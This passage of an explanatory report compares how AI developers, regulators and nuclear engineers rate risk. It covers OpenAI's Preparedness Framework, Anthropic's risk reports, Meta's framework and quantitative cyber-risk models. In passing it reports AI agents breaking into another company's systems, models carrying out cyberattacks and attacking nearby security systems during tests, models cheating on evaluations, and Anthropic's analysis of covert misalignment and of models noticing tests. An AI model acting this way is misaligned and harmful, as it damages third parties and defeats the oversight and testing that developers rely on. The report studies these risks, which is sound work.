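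Neither approach makes it easy for the people affected to challenge a classification. Canada's directive requires departments to tell people how to contest a decision, but sets out no specific procedure for challenging the system's impact level. In the EU, anyone with reason to think a provider has broken the Act can complain to an authority, which can reclassify the system. People can also ask for an explanation of some decisions made with high-risk systems, but they lose that right if the provider has successfully claimed the exemption.

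Consumer groups complained that the EU's 2026 deal weakened important protections, while industry groups wanted more simplification, according to the AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* (2026). Lawmakers defend the shorter registration as more proportionate for systems that pose little risk. Ljungholm objects that enforcement authorities lack the training and resources to verify how complex algorithms work, and that people can't properly respond to a decision that nobody can explain. Better categories wouldn't solve this, because an authority that can't examine a system has to rely on the provider's description of it.

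## Safety frameworks of frontier AI developers

The companies that build the most capable AI models write their own rules for when a model is too dangerous to train or release. Twelve have published these rules as "safety frameworks" since a 2024 summit in Seoul, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). NVIDIA's framework multiplies ratings to get a score. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta rely mainly on capability thresholds. A threshold describes an ability, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon, and the company must take certain precautions once a model has it. When these companies rate the risk itself, they mostly use words such as "very low".

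### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI closely tracks a dangerous capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria, which come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025):

| Criterion | Meaning | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Someone can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm | Likelihood, but only as possible or impossible |
| Measurable | Tests can closely track the capability | The quality of the tests |
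| Severe | Thousands of people could die or suffer grave injury, or the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars | Breadth and depth together |
| Net new | The tools of 2021 could not produce the same outcome at that scale, at that cost or for that kind of attacker | What AI adds |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or no feasible remedy exists | Speed and reversibility |

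A capability must meet every criterion to be on the list. Three areas currently do: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI.

The threshold for severity is very high. The harm from the benefits model that wrongly cut off 300 people would fall far below it, and OpenAI deals with such harms through its other policies. Reversibility matters only for harm that arrives slowly, since a sudden attack meets the last criterion even if people can repair all the damage. OpenAI explains in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that the five criteria pick out risks it should prepare for in advance. That would explain why the last criterion covers harm that is either sudden or irremediable, since in both cases it would be too late to start preparing once the harm occurred.

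Measurability differs from the other criteria because a danger that nobody can test for may be as serious as one that can be measured. For example, OpenAI does not track nuclear and radiological weapons, partly because it cannot fully study their development without classified information. It puts them on a second list, of capabilities that need more research. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion in 2025 because persuasion did not fit the criteria. A slow loss of trust in elections could affect a whole country and be hard to reverse, but it would be difficult to express in deaths or dollars.

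These criteria are from version 2 of the framework, dated April 2025. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August 2026 that a new version was coming. OpenAI was still using version 2's thresholds when it released its GPT-6 Astra model in September.

### High and Critical

In each tracked area, OpenAI defines two levels of capability:

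| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering of a biological threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal |
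| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, for example by making a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

A model at the High level needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before OpenAI releases it. A model at the Critical level needs them during development too. Version 2 didn't specify what safeguards would be good enough for the Critical level, and it required OpenAI to halt further development of such a model until the company had specified them.

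OpenAI uses a decision table, but breadth and likelihood influenced where it set the thresholds. It justifies the High threshold for biology by saying that terrorist attacks would become more likely and more frequent, and the Critical threshold by saying that millions of people could die. It doesn't estimate how much more likely an attack would become.

Automated tests give the first indication of a model's level. A model that reaches a preset score on one of them may have crossed a threshold. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group then weighs the results with all the other evidence and can ask for deeper testing, such as laboratory studies by outside experts. The group makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leaders, who decide. OpenAI treats any test result as a lower bound on the model's capability, because people may later find ways to improve the same model's performance.

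### The decision on GPT-6 Astra

Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. Constantin estimated that the new monitoring required about 20% extra computing.

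OpenAI published the final rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers during training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, Google Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra did far better on this test than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led trials, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system.

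The Critical threshold refers to "many" critical systems and flaws "of all severity levels", but the expert trials that OpenAI describes involved one browser and one operating system, so someone had to judge that these results would generalise. OpenAI was cautious here, but a company under more commercial pressure could have used the word "many" to reach the opposite conclusion.

Two days later OpenAI released the model, as OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records, with its most advanced cyber functions limited to a small group of testers at first. The company had concluded that its safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk. It gave several results in support:

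| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help | 59% | 91.5% |
| Attacks nearby security systems instead of solving its assigned task | 56% | 0% |

These are large improvements, but neither number is a probability of severe harm. If attempts were independent, an attacker who tried ten tricks would get past the refusals at least once about 59% of the time. OpenAI has other defences behind the refusals, including classifiers that look for misuse, so the real rate should be lower. The 0% result doesn't rule out misbehaviour, because a model that misbehaves in 3% of cases still has about a 5% chance of passing 100 tests without a failure.

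The framework calls for a minimum level of effectiveness for each safeguard. *Path to Astra* describes in words what the safeguards must do, such as "robustly prevent" misuse, but doesn't state how often they may fail. When version 2 of the framework came out, the blog ailabwatch argued in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that without a stated level of assurance, the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

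The same vagueness makes it hard to tell whether OpenAI followed its rule about halting development. After its agents broke into another company's systems in the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August. A strict reader could argue that all development of Astra should have stopped on 7 August until OpenAI had specified the Critical safeguards. OpenAI could answer that it had not yet rated the model Critical, and that the new requirements were in place by the time it did.

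The rating is also easy to misread. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) described Astra as a "critical" cybersecurity risk, but OpenAI rated the capability Critical and judged the remaining risk acceptable. Security teams make the same mistake when they treat a CVSS severity score as a measure of risk. OpenAI invites the confusion by giving the capability a memorable label without also labeling the remaining risk.

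### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also uses capability thresholds, including one for automating AI research and one for developing new biological and chemical weapons. Version 3, from February 2026, relies heavily on regular risk reports in which Anthropic argues that the danger from its models is acceptable. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin complains that this version abandons Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it can't give enough assurance about the risk. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a post in the newsletter thezvi, includes his list of objections and also credits the company for some costly safety decisions. If Calvin is right, the quality of the written argument matters more than before, because a weak argument now has fewer automatic consequences.

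Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, devotes a long section to misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The section builds its case from separate claims, each with a verbal likelihood. These are some of them, slightly simplified:

| Claim | Likelihood |
|---|---|
| The models have strong abilities to act covertly | Unlikely |
| A model has severe misalignment that affects all its behaviour and that nobody has noticed | Very unlikely |
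| Safeguards would prevent a catastrophe from known misalignment, or from misalignment that appears only in some situations | Likely |
| Safeguards would prevent a catastrophe from unnoticed misalignment that affects all behaviour | Somewhat likely |

The third claim combines several claims, because Anthropic argues separately about reversible and irreversible threats. The report resembles a risk profile in this respect, but it also combines the claims into an overall rating.

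Terms such as "unlikely" are as difficult to combine as ranks. Anthropic supports the "very unlikely" in the second row with four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, how it trained these models, and its tests of their alignment. Two of these support only "unlikely" and two only "somewhat unlikely". The stronger conclusion can still be correct if the lines of evidence are independent.

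Suppose "unlikely" means 20% and "somewhat unlikely" means 35%, and that each line of evidence alone would move someone from even odds to one of those figures. Four independent lines together would lower the probability to 1.8%. If all four relied on the same assumption, for example that the models don't notice when someone is testing them, the probability might stay near 20%. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

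The difference carries through to the last row. If "somewhat likely" means a 60% chance that the safeguards work, they have a 40% chance of failing. The same verbal ratings are then compatible with a result of 0.7% in the independent case and 8% in the other, before allowing for the chance that a misaligned model never attempts anything catastrophic.

### From "very low" to "low"

In 2026, Anthropic rated the misalignment risk from Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rates the risk "very low", though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 finds no new concerns compared with Claude Fable 5, whose risk it had already rated "very low". The newsletter thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, quotes the qualification that the risk is higher than for models released before Mythos Preview.

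Anthropic then raised a risk rating from "very low" to "low" in its August risk report, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). The rating covers the risk of models tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions. Anthropic cited recent security incidents, including one in which three of its models carried out cyberattacks during tests.

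A reader can infer from a one-step increase on this scale that Anthropic considers the risk higher than before, but not whether the risk rose by 10% or tenfold, because the scale is ordinal. The scale also has range compression, meaning that different levels of risk can receive the same label. Sonnet 5 posed a higher risk than its predecessors, yet the label stayed at "very low", so a reader who followed only the labels would have seen no change until August and then a sudden jump.

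The step also does not show why the rating changed. Anthropic had built two successors to its Mythos 5 model by then, and its staff were using the more capable one heavily, so the danger may have grown. But the cyberattacks involved models that already existed, so they may instead have shown that the earlier rating was too low. If that rating was mistaken, it would cast doubt on Anthropic's method as well as on its newest model.

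The system cards and the risk report provide evidence, such as alignment tests and descriptions of monitoring, but this evidence may not support the exact word. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, praises Anthropic's openness about the limits of its tests but argues that some verdicts are more confident than the methods justify, especially on alignment. The essay does not claim that the model is unsafe. According to Ryan in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Anthropic itself has warned that "safer than its predecessor" only means a better score on tests that someone built.

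Outsiders can check part of the reasoning. In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* summarises the review in a heading as questioning the method but affirming that the risk is low. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

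A reviewer who has only the report can check whether its evidence supports its conclusion, but can't look for evidence that Anthropic missed or left out. More access would help with that, but the "low" rating still couldn't be tested against events the way an EPSS probability can, because nobody has said how many incidents, of what severity, would show that the rating was wrong.

### Meta's outcomes and the EU's code

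Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, starts from harms rather than capabilities. Meta first identifies catastrophic outcomes in cybersecurity and in chemical and biological weapons, then describes scenarios that could lead to them, and then assesses how much a model would contribute. OpenAI credits this framework as one influence on its five criteria.

| Meta's level | The model's contribution to a scenario | Action |
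|---|---|---|
| Moderate | No significant help | Release with suitable safeguards |
| High | Significant help, but not enough to carry out the scenario | Don't release until safeguards reduce the risk to moderate |
| Critical | Would uniquely enable someone to carry it out | Stop development |

Starting from outcomes makes it clearer why a capability matters and keeps a company from focusing on impressive abilities that lead to no serious harm. But the levels measure the model's contribution, so a scenario that would kill 5,000 people and one that would kill 5 million can lead to the same rating. Read literally, the word "uniquely" also creates a loophole. If a rival's model already enables an attack, a second model does not uniquely enable it, even though it gives attackers another source of help.

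Developers can use the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for the most powerful models. Its safety chapter covers four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each one, a developer that signs the code must set measurable risk tiers, normally defined by capabilities, with at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. The developer must also explain in advance how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and include a safety margin.

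The code requires developers to estimate both the probability and the severity of harm, but it does not require a single score. They may express the result as a score, a matrix, a probability distribution or in another suitable form, and even a single word such as "moderate" can be enough. OpenAI has written a separate document for the code, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and continues to use the *Preparedness Framework* for its own approach to the most serious risks, including where that approach goes beyond what the law requires.

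### Scoring the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation SaferAI, rated all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. In the third version of their paper, the overall scores run from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. They also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that adopted the best practice found anywhere among the twelve:

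| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% |
| Overall | 18% | 51% |

Companies can't fix their weakness in risk analysis by copying each other, because even the best existing practices score lower there than in any other area. Stelling and colleagues want each company to state its risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity. The company would then choose a measurable warning sign and the safeguard performance required once that sign appears, and use risk modelling to show that the two together keep risk below the limit. They say a company that can't reach the required performance should pause. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining a tolerance, usually because they used terms such as "severe" or "acceptable"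 without measurable conditions.

Their argument for numerical limits is mostly about accountability. A company that states no limit still sets one through the safeguards it chooses, but outsiders can't see what it is or notice when it changes. In California, a developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but it is hard to prove that a company broke a promise to act "as appropriate".

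The review is a weighted score and has the usual weaknesses of one. The four ceilings average 51%, which suggests that each area counts for a quarter of the total. If so, a company with 75% for governance and zero in the other three areas would score 19%, just above the median, although it would have no way of identifying, analysing or treating any risk. The criteria also give more credit for having a commitment than for its quality, and a written commitment may not match what a company does. However, Stelling and colleagues publish a score, a quotation and their reasoning for all 780 combinations of company and criterion. Readers who distrust the total can use the profile instead, which they can't do when given only a rating of "low".

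### What thresholds leave out

The main objection to capability thresholds is that each describes one ability of one model without explicitly rating how widespread or likely harm would be. For example, a model would reach the same threshold whether a company gave it to 50 vetted security researchers or to 100 million subscribers, but someone would be much more likely to misuse it in the second case.

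Developers have good reasons to start with capability. They can test it before release, but they can't count in advance how many people will use a model to attempt a biological attack. The harms they worry about most have never happened, so there are no accident records from which to estimate a probability, and a made-up one would add false precision. OpenAI points out that such harms may still need strong safeguards. A capability threshold also gives a company time to build safeguards, because it can start when a model gets close to the threshold.

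These reasons justify using thresholds to decide which models need attention, but not leaving the next decision vague. OpenAI reduced the likelihood of harm when it restricted Astra's cyber functions to a few testers. When it called the risk "sufficiently" minimized, it was comparing the remaining risk with some limit. It could publish that limit, even as a wide range, and critics could then debate whether the limit is too high and whether the safeguards meet it. Nuclear regulation uses numerical limits of this kind.

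Thresholds also apply to each developer separately. If ten companies each release a model with a small remaining risk, their combined risk may be large. OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without them. It may do so only if this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could still lower standards across the industry over time.

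In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured, evidence-based arguments about risk before a company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Such an argument would have to address likelihood explicitly, though OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration.

The other proposal would base shared industry thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation of a model's IQ. A common number would make it easier to compare companies and harder for any of them to redefine a threshold when a model approaches it. But perplexity measures general ability, which is even less directly related to harm than the ability to break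 into a browser. Two models with the same perplexity could differ completely in who can use them, what they can control and how well anyone monitors them.

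## Nuclear regulation and quantified models of AI risk

AI developers mostly describe a model's remaining risk in words such as "low", but nuclear engineers have calculated reactor risk since the 1970s. Their work is the strongest argument for Krisper's advice to estimate real quantities instead of ranks.

### Risk as a curve

A risk analysis answers three questions, according to Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*: what can happen, how likely is it, and what would the consequences be? Each possible accident gives a triplet of scenario (*s*), probability (*p*) and damage (*x*), and the risk is the complete list:

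R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …}

To draw this list as a curve, an analyst sorts the scenarios from most to least damaging and keeps a running total of their probabilities. The curve then shows the probability that damage will equal or exceed a given amount.

Two imaginary chemical plants each operate for 10,000 years. In that time, Plant A would have 100 accidents that kill ten people each and one that kills 100. Plant B would have ten accidents that kill ten people each and one that kills 1,000.

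| Accidents in 10,000 years | Plant A | Plant B |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10 deaths | 101 | 11 |
| At least 100 deaths | 1 | 1 |
| At least 1,000 deaths | 0 | 1 |
| Total deaths | 1,100 | 1,100 |

Plants A and B each kill an average of 0.11 people a year, so multiplying probability by consequence gives them the same risk score. But safety work at Plant A has to prevent frequent small accidents, while at Plant B it has to prevent a disaster. Kaplan and Garrick therefore define risk as probability "and" consequence, not probability "times" consequence, and say a single number is "not a big enough concept" to describe it.

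Neither plant dominates the other, because A is worse for small accidents and B for the largest. Kaplan and Garrick accept that some curves can't be ranked. They warn that forcing a ranking by weighting each amount of damage and averaging loses a great deal of information. They suggest showing decision makers both curves and asking whether the safer design is worth its extra cost.

A single curve doesn't show how sure the analyst is, so Kaplan and Garrick draw a family of curves, each with a level of confidence. The 90% curve for Plant B might show the worst accident happening five times in 10,000 years, meaning the analyst is 90% sure the true frequency is no higher.

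The method can also keep breadth and depth apart. Kaplan and Garrick reprint a table about moving spent nuclear fuel 1,000 miles by train. It gives the probability that an accident exposes at least a certain number of people to at least a certain dose of radiation, in an old unit called the mr. These are some of its values, in chances per million shipments:

| | At least 10 mr | At least 1,000 mr | At least 100,000 mr |
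|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 person | 11.7 | 11.6 | 4.24 |
| At least 1,000 people | 11.4 | 2.63 | 0.15 |

Almost any accident that exposes one person to a small dose of radiation would expose a thousand, but a high dose would rarely reach that many people.

### An event tree for a reactor

Serious reactor accidents are too rare for engineers to estimate their probability by counting them. Probabilistic risk assessment instead breaks an accident into steps that are common enough to study. An event tree starts with a problem and branches according to whether each safety system works.

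In this invented example, a reactor loses outside electricity once every 20 years and then needs backup generators to run its cooling pumps. If the generators fail, which happens 1% of the time, a steam-driven pump can cool the core, but this pump fails 10% of the time. If the core is damaged, the containment building fails early in 10% of cases.

| Generators | Steam pump | Containment | Result | Frequency per million years |
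|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | – | – | Core safe | 49,500 |
| Fail | Works | – | Core safe | 450 |
| Fail | Fails | Holds | Core damage | 45 |
| Fail | Fails | Fails early | Core damage and a large early release | 5 |

The frequency of core damage is the sum of the last two rows, or 50 per million years. A full assessment repeats this calculation for burst pipes, fires, floods, earthquakes and other problems, then adds the results.

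The multiplication is valid because these are frequencies and probabilities, not ranks, but the result can still be wrong. Suppose the plant has two generators and each fails to start 5% of the time. If the failures were independent, both would fail 0.25% of the time. The example uses 1% because the same flood or bad fuel could disable both. An engineer who overlooked this would calculate a quarter of the true frequency of core damage. But the assumption of independence is visible, so a colleague who knows that both generators are in the same basement can correct it.

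A harder problem is that the tree may leave out a possible accident. Garrick himself later named incompleteness as the most prominent criticism of quantitative risk analysis. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), a US advocacy group, complains that reactor assessments consider only damage to the core, even though spent fuel pools are also a serious hazard.

Kaplan and Garrick respond by adding a category called "other" for unlisted accidents and estimating its probability from the fact that none has happened yet. This method is less useful for rare accidents. Suppose that reactors have run for a total of 1,000 years without an unlisted accident. The chance of such a record would be only 5% if these accidents happened once every 333 years, but 90% if they happened once every 10,000 years. The record is therefore good evidence against the first rate but almost none against the second, and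 reactor safety is concerned with rates like the second. Kaplan and Garrick add that any alternative to a reactor also has unlisted risks, so an incomplete list is not by itself a reason to reject nuclear power.

### Regulatory Guide 1.174

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses these calculations but doesn't let them settle a decision. NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), the third revision of Regulatory Guide 1.174, covers companies that want to change a reactor's approved design or operation, for example by testing some valves less often. It has five principles:

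1. The change meets the regulations, unless the company is asking for an exemption.
2. It is consistent with defence in depth, which means having several layers of protection: a robust design, systems that prevent core damage, containment, and emergency measures such as evacuation.
3. It keeps sufficient safety margins.
4. Any increase in risk is small.
5. The company monitors the effects.

The fourth principle has numerical limits on two frequencies. The frequency of core damage is a proxy for the risk of fatal cancer, and the frequency of a large early release of radioactive material is a proxy for the risk of early deaths. The NRC derives these limits from its safety goals, which set the acceptable risk from reactors at 0.1% of the other risks that people face.

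| Increase in core damage frequency, per million reactor-years | How NRC normally responds |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 | Considers the change without requiring a calculation of the reactor's total |
| 1 to 10 | Considers it only if the total is below 100 |
| More than 10 | Does not consider it |

The limits for a large early release are ten times stricter.

Suppose the owner of the imaginary reactor wants to test its generators less often, which would raise the chance that both fail from 1% to 1.1%. Suppose also that all other accidents add 30 per million years to the core damage frequency and 2 per million years to the frequency of a large early release.

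| Per million reactor-years | Increase | New total | Limit on the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core damage | 5 | 85 | 100 |
| Large early release | 0.5 | 7.5 | 10 |

The change passes both tests, but the NRC could still reject it for weakening defence in depth. The guide states that "none of the individual analyses is sufficient in and of itself", so a low calculated risk can't make up for removing a layer of protection. This is because extra layers also protect against unforeseen failures, which the calculation leaves out.

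The guide also limits how far a reduction in one risk can compensate for an increase in another, though simply adding the risks together would allow any such trade-off. A company that proposes several changes together can't justify more risk from a fairly likely problem, such as a ruptured steam tube, by reducing the risk from a rare one, such as an earthquake, even if the total risk goes down.

The NRC calls the lines between its categories "intentionally blurry" because the calculations are approximate. It can accept a result slightly over a limit if, for example, the company has used pessimistic assumptions. Companies that are allowed to approve some of their own changes don't have this discretion and have to ask the NRC if a result exceeds a limit. AI developers approve their own releases, and most have no numerical limit.

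Another NRC document describes limiting an event's consequences according to its frequency, so that frequent events must do very little harm and rare ones may do more. Such a limit applies to the whole risk curve, not just its average, and could distinguish Plant A from Plant B.

Critics disagree about whether the system is too strict or too lax. The Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the industry, told NRC that the 2018 revision's factors for judging defence in depth might be too prescriptive. EPRI, a research institute funded by the power industry, reports that newer accident studies show large margins between the frequency limits and the underlying safety goals. If so, a reactor could exceed a limit and still meet the goals. The Union of Concerned Scientists' objection about fuel pools suggests instead that the system is too lax.

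### Numerical thresholds for AI

In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Koessler and colleagues propose limits on AI risk itself. A threshold might cap how many percentage points a model may add to the probability that criminals cause a given amount of economic damage. This limits harm more directly than a capability threshold does, but they consider current risk estimates too unreliable to decide releases. For now, they recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds.

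Kaplan and Garrick would object for a different reason. They argue that no risk can be called acceptable in isolation. A small risk is unacceptable if someone could get the same benefit more safely or remove the risk cheaply, and a larger one may be worth taking for a large benefit. On this view, a company can use a threshold to decide when to stop, but staying below it is not enough to justify a release.

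Using any such threshold requires an estimate to compare with it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) adapts methods from nuclear power and other dangerous industries to produce such estimates. Most of the paper's core team work at SaferAI, as do most of the people who scored the developers' frameworks. They model nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. In each model, the expected yearly loss depends on how many attackers there are, how often they try, how likely an attempt is to succeed and how much damage a success does.

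### From a benchmark to a loss in dollars

One of the nine models covers ransomware attacks on firms with 75 to 250 employees. Groups of about ten criminals break in through a flaw in software that faces the internet, steal data, encrypt the firm's files and demand money. Murray and colleagues first estimate the loss without useful help from AI:

10 groups × 200 attempts a year × 6.4% success × $0.8 million = about $102 million a year

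Even the number of groups takes several steps to estimate. Murray and colleagues assume that 700 criminal affiliates work with the main ransomware gangs and that 200 of these are groups of the right size. They then assume that 40% of the groups attack firms of this size, 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and 29% of those get in through a software flaw. This gives nine or ten groups, with a plausible range of 1 to 40.

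Murray and colleagues then estimate how AI changes each factor. They link each factor to a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks for AI. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws. Experts consider tasks of increasing difficulty and estimate, for each task, how large the factor would be if attackers had an AI system that could do that task and all the easier ones.

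Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, nine of whom made these estimates for the ransomware model. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. They discussed their answers in a workshop and then estimated again. With ten factors and five tasks, each expert had to give 50 estimates per round. To cover all nine risk models, Murray and colleagues also had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulate five different experts.

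A computer simulation combines the estimates. It picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's range, and multiplies the values. Repeating this 100,000 times produces a distribution of losses. The simulated experts' estimates for the best AI of October 2025 gave these results:

| | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 4 | 12 | 58 |
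| Attempts per group per year | 71 | 215 | 588 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 0.4% | 1.6% | 15% |
| Recovery cost per successful attack | $0.28 million | $0.70 million | $1.84 million |
| Total yearly loss | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| Total yearly loss if AI can do every benchmark task | $30 million | $196 million | $2.91 billion |

The top of the range for October 2025 is about 200 times the bottom. Quoting only the middle figure, $103 million, could also wrongly suggest that AI makes no difference, because the estimate without AI is $102 million. The $102 million comes from multiplying single best guesses, while the $103 million is the peak of a very lopsided distribution. When Murray and colleagues compare averages from the two simulations, the risk is higher with AI.

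The human experts expected much larger increases than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times larger. The two groups estimated similar probabilities, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The $1.75 billion is therefore not a safe upper limit. The human experts weren't always reliable either. One gave an estimate that was a third of the figure without AI, and another gave the same answer for every task, regardless of difficulty.

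In two of the other models, AI appears to reduce the risk. These cover espionage and ransomware attacks on large firms. The simulated experts thought that the AI of 2025 might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, which is possible. But Murray and colleagues also blame an error in the estimates, because the simulated experts often gave ranges that were too narrow. For quantities, the average of the distribution is:

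Average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

Suppose the original range for the number of attackers is 0 to 50, with 10 the most likely value and an average of 15. If a simulated expert keeps 10 as the most likely value but narrows the range to 8–12, the average falls to 10 and the expected loss drops by a third. False precision in one input therefore biases the total as well as making it look more certain.

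Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions but suggest that the models can help people compare and prioritise risks. Even this use requires caution, because an error in the ranges may have reversed the direction of the effect in two of the nine models.

### What more data could fix

NRC distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty in reactor calculations, and all three affect estimates of AI risk.

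Parameter uncertainty means not knowing the value of an input. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial that tested whether AI helps novices with biology laboratory work. They estimated that AI multiplied success by about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so it might have cut success by about a quarter or more than doubled it. If a risk model multiplied an expected loss of $100 million by this factor, the result would range from $74 million to $262 million before counting any other uncertainty. A larger trial would narrow the interval, but the estimate would still apply only to the mid-2025 AI models that the participants used.

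Model uncertainty means not knowing how to represent the problem. METR measures an AI model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ran from 11 hours to over 270, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated. Running more of the same tests wouldn't remove this difference, because someone still has to decide whether a model that cheats on a test has shown an ability that matters for the risk in question. For a cyberattack it may well have, since an attacker doesn't care about the rules.

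Completeness uncertainty comes from what the analysis leaves out. Murray and colleagues leave out new kinds of attack that AI might make possible, and improvements in defence. They also assume that every attacker has full access to the AI's dangerous abilities, so a company's safeguards don't lower the estimated risk even if they work.

### Can anyone check the result?

Paté-Cornell (2025) contrasts risk analysis, which gives numerical results, with qualitative assessments, which typically produce adjectives such as "small". Numbers have an advantage when people disagree. A critic might think that 60%, not 40%, of the ransomware groups both steal and encrypt data. That change raises the estimated loss without AI from $102 million to about $154 million. If the result were only "low", the critic could still dispute the reasoning but couldn't show how much the correction matters.

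Murray and colleagues also check their figures against outside data. If every ransomware criminal earned as much as those in their model, ransom payments worldwide would total about $600 million a year, compared with a published estimate of $813 million for 2024. The check is useful, but it covers only ransoms, which are about a fifth of the modelled loss, and not recovery costs, which are the rest.

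The final distribution is much harder to check than its inputs. It describes uncertainty about the average yearly loss, not the loss in a particular year. It also assumes that attackers have unrestricted access to AI and that defenders don't react, which may never be true. Even if the actual loss were a fair test, it could reveal only a very large error, because the range includes both $20 million and $1 billion. A verbal rating such as "high" can't be tested even to that extent.

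The opposing argument is that a number without accident records behind it seems more credible than it should, because other fields base such numbers on those records. Kaplan and Garrick reply that a probability expresses what someone knows, so people need it most when they have little data. This is a good reason to make a guess explicit, but it doesn't make the guess accurate. The nuclear industry also had few accidents to learn from when it began these studies, but it could test pumps and valves repeatedly. Unlike pumps, attackers change their behaviour to defeat safety systems, and they rarely publish their failures.

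Changes in risk are also easier to estimate for a nuclear reactor than for AI. When a company changes how it tests one generator, most of the reactor's risk model stays the same, so many of the model's errors affect the estimates before and after the change equally and cancel out. Fewer errors cancel out for AI, because it can affect the number of attackers, how often they try, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. A threshold on the risk that AI adds would therefore depend on the difference between two very uncertain estimates.

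Whether such a wide range is useful depends on the decision. Suppose a safeguard would halve the ransomware loss. If it costs $2 million a year, it is worth buying even at the bottom of the range, where it would save $4.4 million. If it costs $100 million, it would still save only $4.4 million at the bottom of the range, but $875 million at the top. The case for the expensive safeguard depends mainly on the chance of very large losses. Murray and colleagues say experts find this chance hard to estimate and future models should treat it separately.

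## Rating the actions of AI agents and AI incidents

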